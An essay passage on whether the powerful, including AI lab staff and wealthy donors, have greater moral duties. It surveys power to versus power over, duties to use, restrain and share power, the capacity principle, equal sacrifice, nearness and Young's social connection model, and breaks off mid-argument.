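# Do the powerful owe more? Power, duty and the obligations of people who build transformative technology

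## What the question asks: power, duty and proportion

Many people believe that people with more power have more duties. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true, what about power would make it true, and what the extra duties are. The powerful might have to do good with their power, limit it, or share it.

Much of the dispute concerns rulers, employers and the rich, but it also applies to people who build transformative technology, which changes most areas of life, as electricity did and as advanced artificial intelligence may. The people who run and staff AI labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) decide what those models can do and who may use them. Wealthy donors decide which diseases and fields of research get private money. Whether either group owes more than other people do depends on several distinctions that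 people ordinarily fail to make when they talk about "power" and "responsibility".

### Power to and power over

*Power to* is the ability to bring about an outcome, such as saving a life or releasing a technology. *Power over* is the ability to affect other people's choices or interests whether or not they agree. A surgeon has the power to remove an appendix, and a prison governor has power over the prisoners.

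The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the long history of both ideas. Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means of getting some future good, and Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, "to be able". Max Weber and Robert Dahl meant power over others. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

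Theorists still argue about how power to and power over are related. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power over as one kind of power to, namely the ability to impose one's will on others. Pitkin thought the word had two meanings. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept, because what a person is able to do also depends on her relations with others. Ethicists can leave that argument open, but they should take from it that most large powers fit both descriptions. For example, a donor who has the power to fund mosquito nets for half a country also has power over the villages in the other half.

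This definition of "power over" is wider than Dahl's, since it does not require anyone to give an order or to change what anyone does. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) describes automated systems through which some people exercise power over others by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Its examples include the algorithms that Meta, TikTok and Google use to decide whose speech reaches an audience, even though a user of these services may never receive a command.

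By this definition, power is also an ability, which its holder may never use. Lukes first defined power by its exercise but later changed his mind, calling it a potentiality that "may never be actualized". A landlord who has never evicted anyone still has power over her tenants. This allows for the idea of *domination*, which means being subject to power that someone else can use at will, without having to answer for it, even if they use it kindly.

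### Duties to use, to restrain and to share

A strong swimmer is alone on a beach when a child gets into trouble in the water. If she owes the child anything, she owes a rescue. This is a *duty to use* power, which requires the person who has it to do good with it. It doesn't require her to become a weaker swimmer or to let others decide whether she attempts the rescue.

A landlord who owns the only flats in a small town can raise the rent or refuse to renew a lease, and her tenants have nowhere else to go. People mainly ask her to hold back, by giving proper notice, keeping rent increases reasonable and staying out of her tenants' private lives. This is a *duty to restrain* power, and she can often meet it by doing nothing.

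The chair of a committee writes the agenda, chooses who speaks and can close a discussion. Even a chair with excellent judgement seems to owe the other members a part in the decision. This is a *duty to share* power, which requires letting others hold some of it. But sharing can mean two things. Suppose the committee has $50,000 to spend. If the chair alone decides to spend it on things the members will like, he is *sharing benefits*, because the members gain from his power while he keeps the decisions. If he lets them vote on the spending or veto it, he is *sharing control*.

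These demands can conflict. A swimmer who consults the other bathers before rescuing a drowning child may be too late, and a landlord who hands control of a building to a tenants' association may find that it votes against mending the roof. The demands are also easy to confuse. When a speaker says the powerful have responsibilities, meaning that they should share their power, the head of a company may think it means he should use his. He can then agree with the whole speech and go on making all the decisions himself.

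### General, special and imperfect duties

A *general duty* is one that everyone owes to everyone, whatever their relation. A *special duty* arises from a relation, a role, a promise or a past act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, which calls general duties "natural duties", illustrates the contrast with two people in a bar. One of them sees somebody slip poison into a stranger's drink and must warn the stranger. She may be the only person who can, but her duty is still general, because it rests on the fact that the stranger is a person, and anyone else who saw the same thing would have it too. The other has promised to remind a friend, whenever the friend starts to drink, that he has given up alcohol for Lent. This duty is special, because a bystander who knew and saw the same things but had made no promise would not have it.

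A rough test is to imagine a different person in the same position, with the same knowledge and abilities, and ask whether the duty would pass to them or stay with the person who left.

Power could matter to duty in either way. It may only determine who bears a general duty, as it does with the swimmer. Or holding power may itself be a relation or role that creates new duties, as the office of judge does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the line is hard to draw, since anyone who believes in special duties needs to explain why some positions create them and others, such as happening to be well placed to help, do not. Much of the dispute about the powerful concerns where this line falls. A billionaire's ability to pay for a clinic looks like a matter of being well placed, a health minister's authority over hospitals is plainly a role, and control of an AI lab has elements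 of both.

An *imperfect duty* is binding but leaves a person some choice about when, how and for whom to fulfil it. Charity is the standard case. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, held that people are bound to practise it, though not towards any definite person or at any fixed time, so no particular person can claim it as a right. A lender, by contrast, can claim a specific sum on a specific day. A rich man may therefore do nothing wrong by turning down one appeal for money, but if he turns down every appeal for forty years, he has failed in a duty, even though none of the people who asked can say that he owed them the money. Imperfect duties may be general, like charity, or special, like a parent's duty to spend time with a child.

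### The history of the saying

Most people know the proverb "with great power comes great responsibility" from Spider-Man, but versions of it are much older. In the Gospel of Luke (12:48, in the King James translation), Jesus says that "unto whomsoever much is given, of him shall be much required". The verse closes a parable about a steward left in charge of his master's household. The quoted half could cover any gift, including a talent or an inheritance, but the second half is about people to whom others have "committed", or entrusted, much.

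A version close to the modern wording comes from revolutionary France. O'Toole (2015), in *Saying*, transcribed it from the collected decrees of the National Convention, the assembly that then governed the country, under the date 8 May 1793. In the passage, representatives of the people about to leave for their posts with "unlimited powers" are warned that a great responsibility follows inseparably from a great power. Many people credit the saying to Voltaire, but O'Toole found no support for this.

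By 1817 the idea was common in Britain. On 27 June the House of Commons debated whether to keep suspending habeas corpus, the rule that protects people from imprisonment without legal cause. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records that one member begged the press to apply to itself a maxim it constantly urged on the government, "that the possession of great power necessarily implies great responsibility". Mental Floss identifies him as William Lamb, later prime minister. Lamb was extending a rule about government to newspaper editors, who had influence but held no public office. In the same speech he supported the suspension, which let ministers imprison people without trial.

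*Noblesse oblige*, "nobility obliges", ties duty to rank. Dictionaries usually trace the phrase to the Duke of Lévis's *Maxims* of 1808, though Balzac was already calling it an old saying in the 1830s. The Prindle Institute's *Davos and the Ethics of Noblesse Oblige* finds the ethic in speeches at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Switzerland, where the organisers called those present "trustees". The best argument for the ethic, on this account, is that if a society is going to have an elite anyway, a public-spirited one is better than a greedy one. Its weakness is that it accepts the existing distribution of power and deals only with the duties that follow. It also leaves the powerful to decide which problems count. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, wrote that the rich man should act as trustee for his "poorer brethren", doing for them better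 than they could do for themselves. In the terms above, noblesse oblige includes duties to use power and to share its benefits, but no duty to share control.

The last panel of the first Spider-Man story, published in 1962, includes the line "with great power there must also come – great responsibility!", as quoted in Nieman Storyboard's *And a lean, silent figure slowly fades into the gathering darkness* (2018). The narrator says it, although most people attribute it to Spider-Man's Uncle Ben. Ben got the credit later. According to This Day in Quotes, Spider-Man remembers the line as his uncle's saying in a 1987 comic.

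The older forms of the line mostly address people who hold an office or a trust, such as a steward, a representative or a nobleman with tenants. Someone gave them their power for a purpose, or they held it within a settled relation to the people beneath them. Spider-Man holds no such position. He became strong when a spider bit him, and he blames himself for failing to stop a burglar he could easily have stopped. He has "power to", and if he had a duty to stop the burglar, it was a general one. One can accept all the older sayings as applied to office-holders and still deny that ability alone creates a duty, so their age lends the modern version less support than it appears to.

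### Four meanings of "in proportion"

In 1906 Winston Churchill, then a junior minister at the Colonial Office, told the Commons that Britain's responsibility for the native people of South Africa was "directly proportionate to our power". He added that where there was no power, there could be no responsibility. Few would dispute this second claim, since nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. The first is harder to interpret. Imagine a teacher who has $100,000 and an investor who has $1 billion, which is ten thousand times as much. Both accept that they owe something to people in severe need, in proportion to their power. This could mean at least four things.

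It could mean giving the same share of one's wealth. If the share is a tenth, the teacher gives $10,000 and the investor gives $100 million. This is the easiest of the four meanings to check, and the only one that is proportional in the arithmetical sense, because someone with ten thousand times the wealth gives ten thousand times as much.

Proportion could mean equal sacrifice. A teacher who gives away a tenth of her wealth may have to put off buying a home. An investor with $1 billion who does the same still has $900 million, and her daily life need not change. If the investor's loss is smaller, she has to give more than a tenth to match the teacher's sacrifice. How much more depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

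Or the investor's duty might be stricter, whatever its size. Suppose each of them owes $10,000. The teacher can reasonably keep her money if she loses her job or her father falls ill, but probably only ruin would excuse the investor from paying the same sum. If duties become stricter with power in this way, fewer things outweigh a powerful person's duty, and failing in it is a worse wrong.

The stricter duty and the equal sacrifice are easy to confuse, and a disagreement about swimmers helps to separate them. The *capacity principle* says that whoever is best able to remedy a serious harm has the duty to do so. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, takes a version of it from the political philosopher David Miller, in which responsibility depends on each person's capacity to put things right, and adds that the greater the capacity, the stronger the obligation. Miller himself had a doubt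 about the principle, because "capacity" combines how effective a person would be with how great a burden the effort would be for him. The strongest swimmer on the beach may also be a fearful man, for whom the rescue would be an ordeal. Miller concluded that one must weigh effectiveness against burden before saying whose capacity is greatest. Ballivian would leave burden out. If one man is wearing work clothes that the sea will ruin and another is in a swimsuit, and both are equally likely to reach a drowning child, their duties seem equally strong.

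The disagreement may not matter much with money, because the investor can do more than the teacher and also feels the loss less. It matters more with other kinds of power. An engineer at an AI lab who could expose a serious danger, but would lose her career by doing so, may be both the person in the world most able to expose it and the one who would sacrifice the most.

Finally, the investor might have a wider range of duties. She could finance a vaccine trial, buy the newspaper that reports on her own companies, or close the largest employer in a town. So she may have duties to consult people, to disclose what she spends on politics, or to stay out of certain decisions. These duties don't arise for the teacher, and the investor couldn't fulfil them by giving more money.

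A person can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. The investor who gives away a tenth has matched the teacher's share but probably not her sacrifice, and may have done nothing about the newspaper. The four standards also differ in how well they apply to power other than money. A founder can give up a tenth of the votes on a board, but not a tenth of a decision to release an AI model. Strictness and range apply directly to that kind of power.

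### The positions

Six positions compete over whether the powerful owe more, and why.

- On the capacity principle, being best able to remedy a serious harm is enough to create the duty to remedy it, even for someone who did nothing to cause the harm.
- According to the *nearness argument*, standing close to a decision or a need, often by luck, creates duties to the people it affects who stand further off.
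- The *humility argument* is that the powerful should share decisions because their own judgement and values may be wrong.
- For those who object to domination, power without accountability wrongs the people subject to it even when its holder uses it well, so the holder must make it answerable or give it up.
- Defenders of stewardship hold that the powerful should keep their power and use it well, because dividing it may waste it or pass it to worse hands.
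- Sceptics hold that power creates no special duties, and that the powerful owe what everybody owes, along with whatever they have promised and whatever harm they have to repair.

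## The view that being able to help creates the duty

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost about £464 million, and the world had so far given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the unrecoverable costs of developing Concorde had already passed £275 million. Hardly anyone in Britain had caused the refugees' troubles or promised them anything, but the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that people in rich countries owed them help because they were able to give it.

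Singer's principle has a strong and a moderate version. The strong version says that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The moderate version says that anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do so. Both require a man who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond to wade in, since he will only muddy his clothes. They differ when helping takes a larger sacrifice. The strong version requires a person to keep giving until another gift would cause him and his dependants as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave him nearly as poor as a Bengali refugee. The moderate version might let him stop sooner, because impoverishing a family may itself be significantly bad. Singer believed the strong version. He offered the moderate one to show that even people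 who rejected the strong version would have to stop buying clothes just to look well dressed, and that continuing would be wrong rather than merely ungenerous.

Neither version requires people to give in proportion to their wealth. A richer person owes more simply because she can do more before the sacrifice becomes serious. Suppose that, on the strong version, a person reaches this point when she has only $10,000 left. The teacher with $100,000 must then give away 90% of her money and the investor with $1 billion must give away 99.999%, which leaves them equally poor although their sacrifices are very different.

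### Obligations that run one way

Many political philosophers base what people owe each other on cooperation. On this view, each person accepts limits on what they may do because everybody gains when everybody accepts them. This explains why trading partners should keep their contracts, but it does not easily explain what we owe to those who have nothing to offer in return, such as infants and animals.

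The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, argues that power can create obligations without any exchange. If someone has the power to make a change and can see that it would reduce injustice, she has a strong reason to make it, whether or not she benefits. His example comes from the Sutta Nipata, an early Buddhist text, in which the Buddha argues that human beings have responsibilities to animals because they are so much more powerful. The Buddha compares this with a mother's responsibility for her child. In this argument, she is responsible because she can do things for the child that it cannot do for itself, not because she gave birth to it. Sen thinks people must seriously consider acting on such opportunities, but not that they must act on every one, since there are more than anyone could take up.

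Being able to help seems to explain the duty to rescue a baby in an emergency better than it explains a mother's duty to raise her child. Any adult on a bus can do things for a baby that the baby can't do for itself. If somebody has abandoned the baby on the back seat, the nearest adult should pick it up. But the other passengers don't owe the baby eighteen years of care, whereas its mother owes it that or something close to it.

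The political philosopher Robert Goodin traced duties to vulnerability, by which he meant how much one person's interests depend on another's actions. A baby depends on its mother far more than on other people, partly because everyone else assumes that she will feed it. On this view, the seemingly special duties of parents, doctors and friends are applications of a general duty to protect people who are vulnerable to one's choices. Goodin's account also deals better with power over others than a view based only on the ability to help. A landlord may be no better than anyone else at finding homes for people, but her tenants are vulnerable to her in particular.

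The duties discussed so far are all duties to use power. Sen's argument might lead further, because he describes capability, meaning what a person is able to do or be, as a kind of power. Most writers treat capability as something good for the person who has it, but Sen adds that it also creates obligations for that person, in a way that happiness does not. *Why justice?* reads him as holding that the powerful should use their power to increase the power of the weaker party, as a parent does by teaching a child to read. An employer who took this seriously would train her staff until they could leave her, though she would not have to give them a vote on how she ran the company.

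### Who has to act, and how strong the duty is

David Miller, whose capacity principle the Ballivian essay adapts, starts with the person who needs help and then asks who should give it. The political philosopher Thom Brooks quotes him as saying that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when somebody could remedy it, so we have to hold someone responsible for relieving it. But Miller doesn't think capacity settles who that is. His full theory lists six connections between a person and a harm: being able to remedy it, having caused it, being to blame for it, being responsible for the outcome of one's choices, having benefited from it, and belonging to the same community as the victims. Even writers who use the theory to argue that the rich have large duties tend to rely on more than one connection. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility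 of the Global Affluent* (2024), for example, argues that affluent people are able to help and also have a special relationship to the problem.

In *Rights and human rights*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says that one right can create "waves of duties" for different people. The right not to be tortured gives everyone who might inflict torture a duty not to. It may also give some people a duty to investigate allegations, and others a duty to train the police to make torture less likely. A shopkeeper can meet his duties by torturing nobody, but an interior minister who does the same may still have failed in hers, because she controls the training and the investigations. This is one way power widens a person's duties, even when the right behind them belongs to everyone.

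A stronger claim is that duties also grow with ability. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum defend it in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, using a theory of causation on which people and things have real powers that tend towards certain effects. They argue that if someone should do a thing, then the more able she is to do it, the greater her responsibility to do it. A doctor at the scene of a road accident has more responsibility than an onlooker who knows a little first aid. If a rich man and a poor man both ignore a famine to which they should have responded, both are to blame, but the rich man more so. Mumford and Anjum don't claim that every ability creates a duty. People can talk all day, but they don't have to. A gay athlete might do good by coming out, but others shouldn't blame him if he doesn't, since he could suffer greatly for it.

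They say they are not sure what philosophical principle lies behind these judgements. Their reasons in the swimmer case are that a strong swimmer is more likely to succeed, will probably be quicker, and is less likely to get into trouble himself. These are good reasons for sending him in first when several people could go, but they don't explain why a champion swimmer alone on a beach would owe the child more than an ordinary swimmer alone there would, if either could bring the child back safely. In that case, it seems that either would simply have to go in. So the swimmer example gives more support to the claim that ability decides who must act than to the claim that duties get stricter as ability grows. The rich man's case is different again, because his duty is larger only in that he can relieve more of the famine.

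Mumford and Anjum also describe a duty to acquire power. Suppose a man collapses in front of a woman who knows no first aid. She has no duty to treat him, since she might do harm, but perhaps she had a duty to learn first aid years ago. If so, people can be at fault for being unable to help, and they can't avoid the capacity principle by staying that way.

A duty to acquire the power to help is plausible for first aid, because knowing it gives nobody much power over anyone else, but it is more worrying for other kinds of power. A woman who buys a newspaper to print the truth also gains power over everyone the newspaper might write about. Almost anyone who wants power can say that they need it to do good, and some of them will mean it. Anyone who relies on such a duty therefore has to weigh the risk to other people, and can't assume that the holder's good intentions remove it.

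Knowledge raises a similar problem. In *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Thomas Sinclair imagines a cyclist on his commute who doesn't notice a five-year-old about to fall into a river, though he could have saved the child if he had been looking out. Sinclair thinks the cyclist doesn't commit the kind of wrong a man commits when he sees a child drowning and walks on, because the cyclist never engaged with the child's situation. If that's right, ability isn't enough for the duty. Sinclair acknowledges the obvious reply that failing to engage can itself be wrong. This reply seems stronger the more power a person has, since a minister with a staff can find out which schools beside rivers have broken gates, while a cyclist can't watch every riverbank on his way to work.

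### The arithmetic of equal sacrifice

Suppose the teacher gives away 1% of her $100,000, or $1,000, and the investor wants to match her sacrifice. To work out what the investor should give, we need a rule connecting wealth with well-being.

One common assumption is that well-being is the logarithm of wealth. Every doubling of wealth then adds the same amount of well-being, whether it takes someone from $50,000 to $100,000 or from $500 million to $1 billion. Equal sacrifices are therefore equal percentages of wealth. The teacher gives 1% of her wealth and loses log(100/99) in well-being. The investor loses the same amount if she also gives 1%, which is $10 million.

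Now suppose well-being is minus one over wealth. It still rises with wealth, but each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. The teacher's well-being falls from −1/100,000 to −1/99,000, a loss of about 0.0000001. For the investor to lose the same amount, her well-being has to fall from −1/1,000,000,000 to about −1/9,800,000. She therefore keeps about $9.8 million and gives away about $990 million, or 99% of her wealth.

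Two more assumptions complete the range. The second column of the table shows how much an extra dollar is worth to someone after her wealth doubles, compared with before.

| Well-being from wealth *w* | An extra dollar after wealth doubles | The investor gives | The investor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | worth the same | $1,000 | almost all of it |
| log *w* | worth half as much | $10 million (1%) | $990 million |
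| −2/√*w* | worth about a third as much | $558 million (56%) | $442 million |
| −1/*w* | worth a quarter as much | $990 million (99%) | $9.8 million |

Two people can therefore agree that the rich should sacrifice as much as everyone else and still disagree about whether the investor owes $10 million or $990 million, because they disagree about how quickly an extra dollar loses value as its owner gets richer. Even a small disagreement about this can change the amount greatly. If doubling her wealth cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a third instead of a half, her gift rises from 1% of her fortune to 56%. I would not expect moral argument alone to settle this disagreement.

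Equal sacrifice also implies that a miser who suffers over every lost dollar owes less than a cheerful woman with the same fortune, because he reaches the teacher's level of sacrifice sooner. A defender could avoid this result by ignoring how people actually feel and using a standard measure of what money is worth to someone at each level of wealth. But this gives up part of the original idea, which was to compare what two people really lose. Singer's principle avoids this form of the problem because it compares the giver's loss with the recipient's gain, not with another giver's loss. Someone would still have to decide whether the miser's pain was comparable to the harm of a famine.

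### Whether it demands too much

Singer accepted that, as the world is, people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, resting as much as they need to stay effective. Many readers take this as proof that the argument is flawed. Singer replied that they have to find the faulty step, and that the fact that few people will do all they ought to doesn't show that they have no duty to do it. He also thought that what seems possible depends on what other people do. A proposal that the wealthy give away half their income sounds absurd where a wealthy man who gives 5% is considered most generous, but it might not elsewhere. Aquinas, who was not a radical, held that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

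Goodin similarly argued that if people's ordinary behaviour set the limits of morality, bad behaviour would be excusable whenever it was common. Judith Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, quotes this argument and shares the worry, but rejects the conclusion. In her view, morality is supposed to guide what people do, so it has to take account of what they are like. The usual rule that nobody must do the impossible is too crude, because there is no sharp line between the impossible and the very hard. Lichtenberg will never run a four-minute mile. She has never run an eight-minute mile either, but she has never trained, and she could probably do it if it became important to her. She concludes that a practical morality must consider what it is reasonable to expect of people, and she would put more effort into changing the institutions that make good behaviour hard.

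Some principles of aid are less demanding. Richard W. Miller (2004) defends one that allows luxuries. Roughly, people must care about those in need up to the point where caring more would put their own lives at significant risk of becoming worse. Theron Pummer, whose book Sinclair examines, holds that a threat to someone's life normally requires others to help, but that the sacrifices they would have to make, their autonomy and their personal ties can outweigh this reason. Pummer concludes that a significant proportion of people must spend at least 10% of their time and money helping others.

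All of these limits protect the teacher more than the investor. If the teacher gives away 90% of her wealth, she may lose her security in old age. If the investor does, she has $100 million left and can live much as she did before. A principle that excuses people when giving would make their lives significantly worse hardly excuses the investor, at least until she has given away most of her wealth. So the objection that the capacity view demands too much is strong when applied to ordinary people but weak as a defence of the very rich. It is stronger for the engineer who would lose her career by exposing a danger, because she can't limit her loss to a part she could comfortably do without.

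Brian Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, argues that the very rich can't carry the whole burden. Using the economic data he had for the United States, he calculates that ending clearly unjust deprivation there would take a large percentage of the income of the super-rich. Fortunes have changed since then, so this calculation would need updating. He also argues, independently of those figures, that any good reason for making the super-rich pay for everything would support a much more equal distribution of wealth, and that moving to such a distribution would cost the merely well-off a good deal too.

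### Fair shares and other people's slack

Singer considered the argument that he owed the Bengal refugees no more than £5, because £5 from everyone in his circumstances would be enough and he had no reason to give more than the others. He replied that these premises prove only that he would owe no more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, and it was more or less certain that they would not.

The philosopher Liam Murphy later gave the fair-share view a better foundation. He treats helping others as a shared project, and holds that nobody has to sacrifice more for it than they would if everyone did their part. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Aaron Finley, 2023) counts David Miller among those who agree that a duty to take up other people's slack would be unfair, and Singer and Peter Unger among those who disagree. So Miller, who formulated the capacity principle, does not think that ability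 alone determines how much a person must do.

Suppose ten equally rich people could build a clinic for $10 million, so that each person's fair share is $1 million. Six of them refuse to pay. If the other four must make up the shortfall, they owe $2.5 million each. If they owe only their fair shares, they give $4 million in total, and the clinic may not be built.

The fair-share view looks reasonable for giving money, but less so for rescues. Suppose two children are drowning and a man and a woman are standing nearby. The man walks away. The woman pulls one child out, sees that she could easily save the other too, and goes home because she has done her half. Almost nobody would accept this. Anja Karnein has argued that fairness in such cases is a matter between the people who share the duty, and that the victims shouldn't suffer for any unfairness among them. The woman has a fair complaint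 against the man, but it doesn't justify letting the second child drown. Zofia Stemplowska also argues that people can owe more than their fair share.

I think this reply defeats the claim that a fair share is always the most a person can owe. But it leaves a practical difficulty, because six investors who know that the other four will cover the gap can refuse to pay without harming the clinic. The richer and better known a donor is, the more easily others can rely on her. She might press the six to pay and cover the gap only if patients can't wait, with a right to reclaim the money from them. That would reduce the unfairness without making the patients bear it, though it may not work if nobody can force the six to pay.

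What other people give can lower a person's duty as well as raise it. Critics might object that if everyone gave all they could at once, the refugees would have more money than they could use, and much of the sacrifice would be wasted. Singer replied that people should take account of what others have given or are likely to give, and that later givers owe only what is still needed. A rich person among generous neighbours may therefore owe less than she would among mean ones, although her power to help is the same.

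### Whether it penalises people for becoming able

The capacity principle seems to penalize people for learning useful skills. In many offices, the one person who knows how to mend the printer ends up mending it every day, while colleagues who could have learned to do it get on with their own work. The principle seems to justify this arrangement. Similarly, when a passenger falls ill on a flight, a doctor has to leave her seat to help, while the man beside her, who went surfing while she was at medical school, can go back to sleep.

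One reply is that people usually gain much more from an ability than the duty takes from them. The doctor still has her career, and the investor who gives away a tenth is still very rich. This reply is weaker for the woman with the printer, whose skill brings her only more work. If there is a duty to acquire power, her colleagues may be at fault for never learning, and she can reasonably tell them so. But this makes the view fairer to her by giving everyone else more duties, which strengthens the objection that it demands too much.

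Another reply is that sacrifices add up, and Sinclair reports that Pummer accepts this. Sacrifices that are each small can become large over a lifetime, and this can strengthen a person's permission to refuse. The doctor may have to help on this flight, but she doesn't have to spend her holidays flying in case somebody collapses.

A duty to help can also discourage people from acquiring the ability to help. If doctors could never refuse a patient, fewer people would become doctors, and more patients would go without. Singer made a similar point about whole economies. A country that gave away 40% of its national product might slow its growth so much that it gave less in total than if it had given 25%. So even someone who cares only about how much help people receive has a reason to limit what people who can help must do. That reason applies to a student deciding whether to spend ten years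 training, but much less to somebody who has already made $1 billion and has no plans to make another, and least of all to somebody who inherited it.

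## The view that nearness creates the duty

*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* discusses an aid worker who passes a drowning child while hurrying to catch the weekly plane to a famine relief operation that will stall without him. The paper holds that the child has a right to be rescued by this man in particular, because he has come face to face with her, and that she keeps this right even if he would certainly save more people by hurrying on. A duty to help wherever he could do the most good would instead require him to leave her and catch the plane.

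The nearness argument builds on judgements like this one, but "near" can mean several things. A man standing beside a pond is physically near the child in it. A railway signaller may be fifty miles from a train and still be causally near its passengers, because she controls the switch that keeps the train off a blocked line. A shopper who buys a shirt is socially near the woman who sewed it, because both take part in the same system of making and selling clothes. The staff of an AI lab are near the people their models affect mostly in the causal and social senses, since few of those people live near the office.

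### Distance in space

Singer held that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. He allowed that distance matters when it makes help less certain to arrive. In *Outsiders* (2004) he added that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim about distance itself.

The philosopher Frances Kamm argued in 2000 that nearness can strengthen a duty to help. She tests this with pairs of cases that differ only in distance. In one pair, a traveller is the only person who knows that some children are drowning in a pond, and she can save one of them by putting money into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. The pond is beside her in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm thinks the traveller's duty is stronger when the pond is near. As the University of Southampton's *Charity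 Obligations* summarises her explanation, close things loom larger to human beings than distant ones, and morality lets people act from this point of view. On her account, people who do so acquire strong duties to those near them.

Theron Pummer uses a similar case, which Sinclair describes, to argue the reverse. A hiker's digital map shows a boulder rolling towards a stranger on the other side of a wall. The hiker can pay a sum on his phone to move a bulldozer into the boulder's path. Pummer thinks it makes no difference whether the stranger is 10 feet or 1,000 miles away. Since he and Kamm reach opposite verdicts on cases with nearly the same structure, the cases alone can't settle the question.

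It is also unclear which distance to measure. On the standard view, which Kamm (2012) describes in *The new problem of distance in morality*, the problem is whether people owe more to strangers who are physically near them. Elsewhere she imagines people whose arms reach from one side of India to the other, and proposes that a rescuer may count as near if the means of rescue she controls are near the victim. This would make nearness much more common. A donor who controls a stocked clinic in another country would count as near the patients outside its door, so their distance from her house would no longer excuse her from helping them.

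A better explanation is that nearness matters because other things usually come with it. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* suggests three. A victim usually depends on whoever is close enough to notice her and act in time. The victim and the person nearby also usually meet, and it would be appalling to look someone in the eye and walk away. Finally, people claim control over the space around their bodies, so they should accept some responsibility for what happens in it. Sinclair's wrong-number case shows that the first two can occur without physical closeness. George, in New York, misdials and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts, who collapses during the call. George plainly has to call an ambulance.

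If distance mattered in itself, it could put duties on the wrong people. Anna Hartford points out that, on the usual view of nearness, the countries closest to refugees have the greatest obligation to help them, even if other countries are more able to. The view also gives refugees a reason to make dangerous journeys, because their claim gets stronger when they arrive. These are good reasons to treat distance as a rough sign of who can help and who has noticed the need, and to ignore it when it misleads.

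### A hand on the switch

Causal nearness is a more plausible source of duty than physical nearness. A drone operator who sees someone in danger through a remote camera, and has the only drone in the area, seems to owe a rescue however far away he is sitting. But the capacity principle already explains this duty, since nobody else can help.

Causal nearness adds to a person's duty when their own act would do the harm. Suppose an engineer is about to launch a system that she has good reason to think will injure people, and a journalist could stop the launch with one phone call. Both could prevent the injuries equally easily. But if the engineer launches and the journalist stays silent, the engineer has injured people, while the journalist has failed to protect them. Even libertarians who deny any duty to rescue strangers accept a duty not to harm them. Causal nearness therefore gives stronger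 support to a duty to restrain power than to a duty to use it.

In a large organisation, though, one person's action rarely decides the outcome. Hundreds of people may design, train, test and approve an AI model, and most can truthfully say the company would have released it without them.

### Social connection

The political theorist Iris Marion Young describes a similar problem in the clothing trade in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), where the American retailer J.C. Penney alone had contracts with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The people who sewed the clothes often received less than 6% of the retail price. A factory owner could say that exporters forced his prices down, the exporters could blame the big brands, and shoppers could say they had never heard of the factory.

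Young calls the ordinary way of assigning responsibility, which is to blame or punish the person whose voluntary act caused the harm, the "liability model". She keeps this model for managers who break labour laws or hire thugs to beat workers. But she adds a "social connection model", on which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This includes people who broke no rule and could not trace any particular injury to what they did. They are not to blame for the past, and they can meet their responsibility only by acting with others.

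Young thought the victims share this responsibility, so the garment workers should take part in reforming the factories. She cited research finding that employers' monitoring schemes often failed, or did harm, when they left the workers out. Her model therefore gives some support for sharing control as well as benefits.

The 2005 essay says that power to influence the process affects how much each person owes, but it leaves the rest of that question open. In a longer version, Young (2006) lists four considerations:

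- *Power.* People should concentrate on the injustices they can most influence. A large retailer can often do more about conditions in a factory than the owner, who may be close to bankruptcy.
- *Privilege.* People who gain from an unjust process owe more towards changing it, even if they have little influence. Middle-class shoppers who enjoy cheap clothes are in this position.
- *Interest.* People who stand to gain from reform should help to bring it about. Garment workers have the strongest interest of all in ending sweatshops.
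- *Collective ability.* Members of a union, church or university can act through an organisation that already exists, so they can do more than the same number of unconnected people.

In Young's theory, people become responsible for reforming a process by taking part in it, and their power helps determine how much responsibility they have. A billionaire with no connection to the clothing trade might owe its workers charity, but he wouldn't share the responsibility for reforming it. Under the capacity principle, his money alone could give him that duty.

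Young's refusal to blame makes cooperation easier, since people who feel accused tend to look for someone else to accuse. But it may let the most powerful off too lightly. Maeve McKeown develops Young's ideas in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024). In a review, Ilha (2025) sees the book's more careful account of structural injustice as its main contribution. McKeown distinguishes injustices that nobody has the power to end, those that powerful agents could end, and those that they deliberately maintain. She holds the powerful morally responsible where they could have acted. This seems right, because a brand that could raise wages at little cost has less excuse for not doing so than a shopper who can't raise them across an industry.

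### From nearness to sharing the decision

None of this yet shows that people close to a decision should let others make it with them. Imagine that a ship sinks and twenty survivors climb into a lifeboat. One man happens to sit down beside the tiller. Two islands are within reach, and all twenty will have to spend the winter on whichever one he steers for. If the sea is calm, it would be wrong for him to choose the island he likes best without asking anyone. The argument behind this judgement might go as follows:

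1. A few people stand close to a decision that will affect everyone.
2. They stand there partly by luck.
3. The others have as much at stake as they do.
4. So the few hold the decision partly on the others' behalf.
5. So they should give the others a share in it when there is time.

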